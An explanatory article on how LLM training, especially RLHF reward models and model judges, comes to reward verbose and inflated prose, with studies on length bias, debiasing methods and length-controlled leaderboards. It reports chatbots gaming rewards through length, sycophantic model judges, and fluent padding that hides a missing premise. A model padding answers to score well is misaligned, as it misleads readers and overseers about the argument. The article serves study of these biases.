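# Verbose and inflated prose from language models, and what it does to readers' grasp of the argument

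## Padded prose and the argument it can hide

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People use them to write reports, answer questions and explain decisions, and many readers find the results wordy. The labels for suspected AI writing in *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) include "a lot of words about not much", "peacock phrasing" and "florid prose". Many of the paper's labels are in the shorthand of Wikipedia's editors.

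Wordiness matters most in texts that are supposed to give reasons. Someone deciding whether to accept a recommendation has to find the reasons and judge whether they support it, and long, fluent prose might make both harder. Testing this requires definitions, because people use "verbose" for several different faults.

*Padding* means words that an editor could remove without losing any claim, reason or qualification. *Stylistic inflation* means vocabulary, emphasis or framing grander than the content supports, such as calling a delivery of parts "a transformative milestone". *Verbosity* means that a text is longer than the reader's purpose requires, whether because of padding or because it includes true and interesting content that this reader can't use. *Information density* is the amount of content per word, though researchers measure content in several ways, which do not always agree.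 The *underlying argument* is the text's premises, steps and conclusion.

Length is separate from all of these. A production plan that explains why each stage takes as long as it does, and what happens if a supplier is late, might run to two pages with nothing to cut. A single sentence can leave out the one reason its conclusion depends on. Short text can even be hard to follow when it is dense, meaning so compressed that readers have to reconstruct words or steps for themselves.

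### A launch date, with and without the reason

Suppose a manager asks a chatbot when a new product can go on sale, and gets this answer:

> Parts arrive on 12 May. Assembly takes six weeks. So the product cannot launch before 23 June.

That is 17 words, with two premises and a conclusion. Six weeks is 42 days, and 42 days after 12 May is 23 June. (The argument also relies on two things that any reader will supply: assembly cannot start before the parts are there, and nobody launches a product in pieces.) Now suppose the answer is this:

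> Launch timing is a pivotal consideration for any product, and it deserves careful attention. With the parts scheduled to arrive on 12 May, and taking into account the full range of assembly requirements that must be met before a product of this quality can reach customers, a comprehensive review of the timeline makes it clear that the product cannot launch before 23 June.

This one has 63 words and sounds, if anything, more careful. Some of its wording is inflated. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) lists both "pivotal" and "comprehensive" among the 100 adjectives that AI uses disproportionately often. More seriously, the passage omits how long assembly takes, and without that the date does not follow. Changing "assembly requirements that must be met" to "assembly requirements, which run to six weeks and must be met" completes the argument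 again and adds only five words, for a total of 68.

| | Plain | Padded, six weeks included | Padded, six weeks missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise: parts arrive on 12 May | stated | stated | stated |
| Premise: assembly takes six weeks | stated | stated, inside a long clause | absent |
| Conclusion: no launch before 23 June | stated | stated | stated |
| Words | 17 | 68 | 63 |

Padding can hide an argument by burying a step or by covering for a missing one. A buried step takes longer to find, and a hurried reader may overlook it, but anyone can recover it by cutting the padding. If the step is missing, cutting can only make the gap easier to see. Without its padding, the 63-word answer is 13 words long: "Parts arrive on 12 May, so the product cannot launch before 23 June". It still gives no reason for the date, but most people would notice the gap and ask what happens between mid-May and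 late June. In the longer answer, a phrase about "the full range of assembly requirements" appears where the reason should be, and a reader may mistake it for one.

The difference matters when the answer is wrong. Suppose assembly takes three weeks, so the product could launch on 2 June. A manager who knows the workshop will notice the error in the plain answer, which says "six weeks". The answer with the gap gives only a date, so it has no false premise for the manager to notice.

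A text can be dense with information and still lack a premise its argument needs. The plain answer makes three claims in 17 words and the remnant makes two in 13, so both average about one claim for every six words.

### The argument on the page and the computation in the model

A clear argument isn't necessarily a faithful report of how the model reached its answer. The model may have reached 23 June by adding 42 days to 12 May, or it may have copied the date from an old email in its input and then composed the two premises because answers of this kind usually come with reasons. The plain answer would read the same in both cases, and the manager could check it the same way, with a calendar and a call to the workshop. That check verifies the launch date, which is enough for planning a launch, but the manager learns very little about the model from it. An auditor who wants to know whether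 the model would have given a different date to a different customer would need more than this check.

A chatbot would write the 63-word answer partly because of how developers train it. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text, and it picks up grammar, facts and many styles of writing, including padded ones. Developers then usually train it on examples of good answers, a step called *supervised fine-tuning*. Next, in *reinforcement learning*, the model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the kinds of answers that score higher. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the reward derives from people's preferences. Raters compare answers and pick the better one, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict their picks, and its predictions serve as the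 reward. If the reward model comes to favour longer answers whatever their quality, a fault known as *length bias*, the chatbot learns to write at length. With *verifiable rewards*, a program scores the answer by checking, for example, whether the final number is right or whether code passes its tests, and the prose around the answer need not affect the score.

The mix of these stages seems to affect how much a model writes. *Ministral 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of models from the French company Mistral, compares the chat version with Qwen 3, a Chinese model. Qwen 3 went through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems before general reinforcement learning, and Mistral's model did not. Mistral's developers think this probably explains why the two differ in verbosity. They also tried adding long worked reasoning to the chat model's training examples. Its scores on science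 and mathematics tests rose, but it began to produce "excessive reflection, internal monologues and backtracking", which they considered unnatural in a chatbot.

### Long words and brain scans

Psychologists were studying inflated prose well before there were chatbots. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, asked whether long words make a writer seem intelligent. In his poll of 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4% admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. For his first experiment, he took excerpts from six personal statements for graduate school applications and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. A milder version replaced every third such word. The content stayed roughly the same, so the experiment tested the effect of inflated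 vocabulary rather than padding.

Seventy-one students each read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence. These two answers were combined into a score from −7 to +7. The original excerpts averaged 0.67, the milder versions −0.17 and the fully inflated ones −2.1. The evidence is weaker than the paper suggests, because it reports a p-value below 0.05 for the difference, but the test result it gives, F(2, 70) = 2.46, corresponds to about 0.09. The simple correlation between complexity and rating, −0.24, is significant at the 0.05 level.

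Replacing words by rule can produce bad English, and readers may have been marking that down. To test this, Oppenheimer replaced the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with short ones, again by rule. Readers of the simplified version rated its author as more intelligent than readers of the original did (4.80 against 4.26 on a seven-point scale). He also gave students one of two translations of a paragraph by Descartes. Those with the plainer translation thought more highly of the author, even when they knew it was Descartes.

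Oppenheimer's explanation is fluency, or how easily a text reads. An ugly, difficult typeface lowered ratings of an author's intelligence from 4.50 to 4.04, even though the words were the same. When the difficulty had an obvious cause unrelated to the author (a printer short of toner), ratings rose from 4.0 to 5.0, apparently because readers overcorrected. If fluency is the right explanation, the finding may not carry over well to chatbots, because their grand words tend to come in sentences that read smoothly. Oppenheimer also had readers judge the writer and did not ask whether they had followed an argument.

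In 2008 Deena Weisberg and four colleagues published an experiment that suggests the opposite. Participants read about a psychological finding and then rated an explanation of it. Good explanations gave a mechanism, and bad ones only restated the finding. Some explanations of each kind also included a logically irrelevant remark about the brain. One item concerned the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact they know themselves. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. The version with the added remark began by attributing the effect to frontal lobe circuitry revealed by brain scans.

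Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) summarise the results in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. The irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of the bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 students of cognitive neuroscience, but not among 48 experts, who found good explanations less satisfying with the neuroscience than without it. This is similar to the example of the launch date with the missing six weeks, because a circular explanation lacks a mechanism and the mention of the frontal lobe hides the gap.

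The remarks about the brain also made the explanations longer, and length alone might have impressed people. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites earlier work in which people preferred longer explanations, even ones that added only an empty label for the thing to be explained. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) therefore varied length and neuroscience separately. They added superfluous wording about psychology to the explanations without neuroscience and shortened those with it, so that each kind had a long and a short version. Undergraduates and online workers rated the explanations from −3 to +3. Long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12. Explanations with neuroscience averaged 0.34 and those without it 0.11, and the two effects were independent.

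The added psychological wording is very nearly pure padding, since it lengthened the explanations without changing their content, and it made them slightly more satisfying. In the same experiment, readers rated good explanations 0.71 points higher than bad ones, about three times the effect of length. On average, readers could tell a mechanism from a restatement, but the extra words made the difference somewhat harder to see. In a second study, Weisberg and colleagues asked people to choose between a good and a bad explanation. People generally chose the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience.

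Later work has mostly confirmed the neuroscience effect but found it to be small. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect among laypeople. In their own online study of 430 people, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among less expert readers. In their classroom version, 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen, tested over 13 years, each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to +2. Adding brain scans instead lowered the good explanation's score from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed the bad one's (−0.04 without them, 0.07 with them). The classroom study tested only one item, and the ratings varied a good deal from year to year.

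Long words lowered readers' opinion of a writer, while irrelevant neuroscience raised their opinion of an explanation. People were judging different things in the two cases, and the kinds of inflation also differed. Words from a thesaurus make a sentence harder to read, whereas a sentence about brain scans is easy to read and lends authority. Neither result is a safe basis for predicting how an inflated chatbot answer affects its reader. That effect has to be studied directly, which requires a way to measure padding.

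### Measuring padding

One approach begins with the shortest answer that would do. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, wrote 304 prompts for which a brief answer suffices, together with that brief answer. For "Who wrote 1984?" it is "George Orwell", 13 characters. A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters by which its reply exceeds the brief answer, or zero if it is no longer:

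score = max(0, length of reply − length of brief answer)

They took the median score in each of three categories (unclear messages, simple factual questions and one-line coding tasks) and averaged the medians. They counted only the final visible answer, not any reasoning that the model's provider reports separately. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the least wordy of the 76 models they tested, overshooting by about 23 characters. GPT-5.2, a much newer and more capable model, overshot by 87. A model could be terse in one category and wordy in another. Grok 4 Fast, for example, overshot by 1.5 characters on coding tasks and by 153.5 on factual questions.

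Under the definitions above, this measures verbosity, which includes padding but is broader. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, some of the models answered Jupiter and then added its diameter and mass. Nobody had asked for those facts, but cutting them would lose claims. The method also needs prompts with an agreed shortest answer, which few arguments have.

*ConCISE* (Ghafari, Kol and colleagues, 2025) measures padding by how far a text can be shortened, without comparing it to an agreed answer. A language model writes a summary in new words, a second summary made of sentences from the original, and a copy with inessential words removed. A further check tests whether the meaning and all the names and dates have survived. The method was tested on answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages and on padded copies of them, which GPT-4o wrote under instructions to add filler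 and repetition but no new facts. The method's scores correlated with three people's conciseness ratings at between 0.47 and 0.63, depending on which model did the shortening. The method agreed with people on which of two answers was more concise 90% to 94% of the time, compared with 39% for a GPT model simply asked to choose.

The test was easy because the instructions also told GPT-4o to make the padded copies notably longer, so a word count alone might have done well. A model told to keep a text's content also may not do so. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models significantly change the meaning of human writing even when told to make minimal edits, so an experimenter who has a model pad or trim a text needs to check that every claim survived. Padding scores also don't show whether a text contains an argument. In the launch date example, pruning removes three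 quarters of the padded answer that includes the six weeks and nearly four fifths of the one that lacks them, so both score poorly even though only one contains an argument.

Some measures of information density effectively measure only length. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) measured density as keywords per word. All but the shortest replies reached the cap on the number of keywords, so the score was almost exactly the inverse of length, and the paper rightly does not treat it as independent evidence of efficiency.

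The alternative is human judgement, and the most detailed scheme for it comes from Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*. They asked 19 people who work in writing, linguistics, philosophy and computing to define "slop", a popular word for low-quality machine-made text, and turned the answers into codes for annotating stretches of text. *Density* marks passages that use many words to convey little, such as one that opens "In today's fast-paced modern world of cutting-edge technology and innovation". *Verbosity* marks flowery or long-winded wording, such as a 36-word sentence about a barista's care and attention that amounts to "I enjoyed the coffee". *Word complexity* marks needless jargon and comes nearest to stylistic inflation. Other codes cover relevance, factual errors, bias, repetition, formulaic structure, coherence, naturalness and tone.

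Three professional copy-editors, each with at least 15 years' experience, applied the scheme to news articles, some of them written by people, and to short answers to search queries. They first judged whether each text was slop overall, and barely agreed. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 between pairs of editors. On another statistic, better suited to rare labels, agreement was 0.07 to 0.21 for slop overall and 0.55 for the density code. The density figure is higher mostly because two editors hardly ever used the code and agreed with each other at 0.94. The third used it far more often and agreed with the other two at only 0.23 and 0.30, so these editors had quite different thresholds for when a passage says too little.

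The editors were more likely to call a text slop if they had given it more density marks, both among the news articles and in the collection as a whole. Language models did not work as replacements for the editors. Given the same guide, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini called between 3% and 8% of the texts slop, while the editors called about 35% slop. Shaib and colleagues also list automatic measures of density. One estimates the number of ideas in a text by counting its verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions, so even an empty adjective counts as an idea.

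The scheme has no code for a missing premise. The closest code, coherence, covers inconsistencies in an argument, and the 63-word answer about the launch date has none. An editor following the guide would probably mark the answer for density and verbosity, but would have no label for the missing six weeks.

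## How training on human ratings rewarded length

Turning raters' choices between two answers to a question into a numerical reward takes a formula, and the standard one comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Developers adjust the reward model so that the formula gives high probabilities to the raters' choices. They do this by minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs.

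The formula does not include the rater's reasons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions can change and suggested checking the latest sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct and many times longer. A reward model can fit this choice by rewarding correctness, caution or length, and length is by far the easiest to detect.

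Suppose that, after training on many such pairs, a reward model adds 0.4 to the reward when an answer has 200 extra words. If two answers are equally good and one is 200 words longer, the model predicts that raters will prefer the longer one with probability sigmoid(0.4), or about 60%. That is a mild preference, but the chatbot is trained on the reward itself, not on the results of comparisons. The extra 200 words therefore raise the reward by 0.4 every time, and training strengthens whatever produced them.

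Developers limit this growth in length with a penalty. Training maximises the reward minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the chatbot has drifted from its state before reinforcement learning. Training favours extra words only while the reward they add exceeds the penalty they add.

### The experiments of 2023

Researchers noticed early that answers grew longer during RLHF, and mostly put it down to a quirk of PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the apparent improvement was just length. They trained Llama-7B, a small open model from Meta, on three datasets of paired answers. WebGPT has 19,600 human-rated comparisons of long answers to open-ended questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts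 as better. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies that a model wrote under different instructions, for example to be unhelpful in one, so no human judged them.

Singhal and colleagues grouped answers from before and after reinforcement learning by length, in bins 20 tokens wide. If training had improved the answers in ways other than length, answers from after training would score higher than earlier ones of similar length. They averaged these within-bin gains and divided by the total gain in reward to estimate the share that didn't come from length.

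| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average answer before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model, usual reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

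On WebGPT, length accounted for about 98% of the gain in reward. That figure is shaky because the answers grew so much that few from before training were similar in length to those from after. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty for drifting from the original model, which kept the lengths closer together, length still accounted for 85%. The figure for Stack may be lower partly because the starting answers were already close to the maximum length.

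They then discarded the reward model altogether and calculated the reward from a token count:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is the target length, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT. A 156-token answer earns a reward of 1 and a 78-token answer earns 0.5, whatever the content. This length-only reward did about as well as the usual reward in all three settings (last row of the table).

The judges were simulated raters built on OpenAI's models, which might favour long answers. Singhal and colleagues checked this by having the untrained model write eight answers to each question and submitting the longest to the judges. On WebGPT, these answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. Answers from the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, so the judges weren't choosing on length alone. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the original model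 discouraged repetition and rambling, so the model lengthened its answers with fuller descriptions instead. If they are right, a reward for length can add some content as well as padding.

They also tried seven countermeasures. Four changed the reinforcement learning by strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model, leaving out very long answers, subtracting reward for length, or rescaling the rewards. Some runs failed to learn. The others mostly produced answers that were shorter than ordinary RLHF's but longer than the starting model's, and the judges preferred none of the results to ordinary RLHF's.

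The other three changed the data for the reward model. Balancing the pairs, so that longer answers lost as often as they won, worked well on Stack, where answers shrank to 148 tokens and beat those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, however, the balanced reward model matched raters' choices on only 52.6% of pairs, barely better than chance, and on RLCD its rewards still correlated with length at 0.62. Adding pairs in which the losing answer belonged to a different question made reward models less sensitive to length without making them less accurate, though the chatbots still wrote longer answers than before training. Training only on pairs that were difficult for a first reward model did not improve on ordinary RLHF in any setting.

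In the WebGPT data, raters preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, yet among eight answers to the same question, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how reward models learn. For most pairs, the model never gave either answer a high probability of being better. When it did, it usually favored the longer one, both when it agreed with the raters and when it didn't, so the data's slight preference for length became the main thing it learned.

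Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found a weaker relationship between length and reward than Singhal did, using comparisons that Anthropic had collected on helpfulness and harmlessness. The correlation was 0.39, 0.28 or 0.18, depending on the model, so length explained between 3% and 15% of the variation in reward. Part of the difference from Singhal's figures may come from pooling answers to different questions. The Bradley–Terry formula fixes only the difference between rewards for answers to the same question, so comparing rewards across questions adds noise.

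Shen and colleagues trained a second, much smaller reward model with the main one, adding random noise to its input so that it would learn little besides length. During training, the two models' outputs were combined to predict the raters' choices. Because the small model accounted for length, the main model could rely less on it, and only the main model then supplied the reward. This lowered the three correlations to 0.30, 0.22 and 0.15. Human judges compared the resulting chatbot with one trained by ordinary RLHF and gave it 57% of the points, with half a point each for a tie.

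Both studies show how length bias arose in small models trained with 2023 methods, but their percentages are not estimates for current chatbots.

### Do raters want more words or more content?

Raters may prefer longer answers because they often contain more information, which would explain these results. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a paper about removing length bias, acknowledges that thorough explanations with supporting evidence typically get higher ratings than brief, vague ones. The 2023 experiments sorted answers by length without checking what the extra words contributed, so they can't show how much of the extra length was padding.

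A better test lengthens an answer while keeping its content as constant as possible. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on length and, separately, on four other features: lists and similar structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each so that it exaggerated the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both.

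Four reward models scored both versions. Three crowd workers also compared each pair, and the majority decided which was better. The exception was vagueness, for which the researchers judged the answers themselves. The reward models gave the longer version the higher score in 60.1% of pairs, but people preferred it in 33.7%.

This is evidence against the innocent explanation, at least as a full account, but the test doesn't isolate padding. In the paper's sample pair, the short answer is that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The lengthened version recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so it contains more information. It also inflates "strengthens muscles" into "muscular fortification through resistance training". Readers who simply wanted more content should have liked the added detail, but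 the pompous wording may have put them off. The readers were also divided, since the reported agreement rate implies that about five in six of the majorities on length were two votes to one.

The results for jargon suggest how a reward model could learn the wrong thing even if the innocent explanation is right about raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from their reward models' training data. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. In the experiment, where the rewriting added jargon and little else, people chose the version with jargon only 20.9% of the time, but the reward models scored it higher in 47.5% of pairs. In ordinary answers, jargon probably comes with other things that people value, such as expertise, so a reward model trained on those answers can easily learn to reward the jargon itself.

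If longer answers usually contain more information, raters will often have good reason to choose them. The reward model could then learn to score longer answers higher even when the extra length adds no information.

In the experiment by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins described above, people too found explanations slightly more satisfying when they contained superfluous wording. But those readers scored each explanation, whereas the crowd workers compared two versions of the same answer and had to justify their choice in writing. Padding is probably easier to notice next to a shorter version with the same content. In ordinary RLHF, the two answers usually differ in much more than length, so raters don't get that help.

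Some of the reward models' preferences matched those of people. The reward models favoured the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. They were also close to people overall on sycophancy, but chatbots used as judges were not. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

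### Taking length out of the reward

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried correcting the reward models with counterexamples. They took existing comparisons in which neither answer had a given fault and used GPT-4o to add the fault to the losing answer. They then trained the reward models on the new pairs, with the original winner still marked as better. After training on 1,000 such examples for length, the models chose the longer version about 15 percentage points less often, which brought them closer to people's choices. The models' scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

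Agreement with people on individual pairs improved much less. Before the correction, the reward models often disagreed with the human majority about which version was better. Afterwards, disagreement on length was 3.4 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval: 17.8 points lower to 11 points higher). The corrected models chose shorter answers more often, but the data don't show that they did so in the cases where people preferred them. For structure, where the models had needed little correction, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%.

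Zhao and colleagues remove the bias without writing new examples. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. It will usually learn some length bias, and at this stage the researchers let it.
2. Train a small second network that receives only the number of tokens in an answer and tries to predict the reward. The training maximises the correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards. Since the network has no other information, its predictions capture the part of the reward that length alone can predict.
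3. Resume training the reward model with a second term in its loss, the absolute correlation between its rewards and the small network's predictions. The reward model now has to match the raters' choices while keeping its rewards unrelated to length. Training switches between the two networks every eight steps, so that the small one can find any length pattern that remains.

In the curve the small network learned, reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly. Simpler methods don't account for this change because they subtract a fixed amount of reward per token, which assumes that each extra token earns the same bonus.

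With a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on comparisons where raters chose the longer answer, which made up 58% of the test set. Where raters chose the shorter answer, it rose from 56.9% to 65.7%. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.8%. With Google's Gemma2-9B, the drop and the gain were both larger, and overall accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

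Zhao and colleagues do not regard the fall as a real loss. They point out that a model that always picked the longer answer would score 100% on those pairs without understanding anything. This is a fair criticism of the old score, part of which came from that shortcut. But their method penalises any relationship between length and reward, even when longer answers earned more reward because they were more complete. They acknowledge that the true correlation between length and human preference may not be zero. Some of the seven-point fall may therefore come from good, thorough answers that the corrected model now marks down.

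The gains are easier to see in chatbots trained with these reward models. Zhao and colleagues used each reward model to relabel 8,000 comparisons, then trained chatbots on them by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reinforcement learning stage. With Qwen, the chatbot trained on the corrected labels averaged 174 tokens per answer instead of 254. GPT-4 preferred its answers to the starting model's 62.2% of the time, compared with 58.6% for the chatbot trained on the uncorrected labels, after adjusting for GPT-4's bias toward longer answers.

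Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, enforce much the same independence between reward and length by sorting answers into bins by length and penalising the reward model when the distribution of rewards differs from bin to bin. The danger is also the same. If the long answers in a dataset really are better on average, the penalty discourages the reward model from correctly giving them higher rewards.

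### Grammar and favourite words

Training also changes how models write at a given length. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took thousands of English texts, from academic articles to television scripts, and gave models roughly the first 500 words of each to continue for 500 more in the same style. The researchers compared each continuation with the author's own next 500 words by counting 66 grammatical and rhetorical features in both.

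The researchers compared Meta's Llama 3 base models, which had only been pretrained, with the instruction-tuned versions. The base models used most features at close to human rates. The tuned models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people did, and GPT-4o used them 5.3 times as often. In one GPT-4o sentence, a wrestler "dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows". Tuned models also used up to twice as many nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development" and "robustness". Larger models were generally no closer to human style than smaller ones.

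Reinhart and colleagues call this style "informationally dense". Their measure is based on grammatical features such as nominalisations, not on how many claims a text makes, so a passage can be dense in this sense and still be padded. The vocabulary also shows signs of inflation. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. Reinhart and colleagues suggest that such words may reflect a tendency towards "grandiose, if hollow, summative sentences".

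In the essay-writing experiment in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, essays written with a model also had 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote unaided, and half as many pronouns. Even when asked for minimal edits, models increased adjective use by 40% to 87%. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Rios and colleagues, 2026) found less varied grammar, and especially less varied vocabulary, in news text from newer, tuned models than in text from older, untuned ones. The models differed in both age and tuning, so the comparison cannot show which caused the difference.

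None of this shows that human ratings are the cause, because instruction tuning includes supervised fine-tuning as well as training on preferences, and companies rarely publish the details. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to isolate the effect of human ratings. They gave a small Llama base model and its tuned counterpart the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and compared the words in the continuations. The tuned model used "underscore" 125 times per million words, and the base model used it about 4 times. The largest increase, more than 8,000% for "nuanced", is less meaningful than it seems because the base model hardly ever used the word.

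Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters like these words. The tuned model wrote many versions of 50 abstracts from the same sets of keywords. The researchers picked 30 pairs of equal length, in which one version had many of the favoured words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people, mainly in Africa because companies often hire raters in poorer countries. After they excluded careless participants, 4,039 ratings remained. Raters chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time. Because the paired versions had the same length and nearly the same content, the experiment tested vocabulary rather than padding.

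By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 52.4% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of only about 0.1. Training could still exploit a difference that small, because the reward applies to every answer. But the preference may not exist. Juzek and Ward report a p-value below 0.01 from a test that treats all the ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people, but they tested its estimate, 0.524, against zero when they should have tested it against 0.5, an even split. Testing against 0.5 with their figures gives a p-value of about 0.13.

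Some favoured words may have put people off. People chose the version with the wordier vocabulary only 46.6% of the time when it included "nuanced", against 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison and say it needs more data.

Later writers disagree about how much their work establishes. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) credits them with concluding that preference training is the most likely origin of words such as "delve". *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on chatbots' tendency to correct a phrase with a stronger one, describes their earlier study of "delve" as consistent with a role for RLHF but inconclusive. This more cautious reading fits the numbers better, because tuned models clearly overuse certain words but the evidence that raters taught them to is limited.

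Models overuse certain words in other languages as well as English. The Korean paper also describes a study in which Juzek compared GPT-4.1's continuations of news articles with human text in 34 languages. A verb meaning roughly "emphasise" was among the overused words in 24 of those languages. We would expect this if models had learned to overuse such words from mostly English preference data and carried the pattern into other languages, but English examples in supervised fine-tuning could have the same effect.

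## Chatbot leaderboards that had to correct for length

People's choices between pairs of answers also decide which chatbots come top in public rankings. The best known is Arena, which started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was for a time called LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names after the vote and counts only votes cast before then. It then fits the Bradley–Terry formula to the results, with one score for each model instead of one for each answer. On Arena's scale, which resembles chess ratings, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

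Votes take time to collect, so developers often use a language model as the judge instead. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a popular ranking of this kind, AlpacaEval. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both respond to a fixed set of 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo also judges each pair of answers and gives a probability that the tested model's is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

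In both rankings, as in RLHF, anything that attracts votes raises the score. AlpacaEval's designers randomised the order of the answers but did not correct for length, because people in the designers' own data had shown similar biases. Ignoring length became a weakness once developers were competing on the leaderboard. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, it won 64.3% of the time against its own ordinary answers. When they told it to be as concise as possible without losing necessary information, it won 22.9% of the time. The detailed answers probably had more content as well as more padding, so these figures show the effect of length, not of padding alone.

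### Early tests of model judges

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes a test of padding alone. The researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the new list in front of the old one, so that the answer made every point twice. A judge failed if it preferred the longer answer. The results suggested that any of the judges could fail, though GPT-4 failed much less often than the others. The judges called a tie when given two identical answers, so they were not simply choosing at random. The test was small, the padding was crude, and the judges are now several generations old.

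*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that it was hard to tell whether debating models were improving or merely writing more. In a tournament judged by GPT-4 Turbo, debaters had to use arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, and ratings rose with the word count. A longer argument has room for more reasons, so the judge could have had good grounds for preferring it, but the paper also reports that model judges favoured longer arguments of lower quality.

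Human judges may have had a similar bias toward longer answers. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) re-examined the judgements by GPT-4 and 58 expert annotators that were released with the 2023 paper, and found a strong correlation between answer length and win rate for both. This doesn't show bias, because the models that wrote longer answers may also have written better ones.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

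Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with three terms:

log-odds of winning = model term + length term + instruction term

The log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of winning. The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The length term is

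φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference)

where φ, estimated separately for each model, is how much length affects its chances. The tanh function flattens out, so extra length brings less and less. A difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76, two give 0.96, and three give 0.995.

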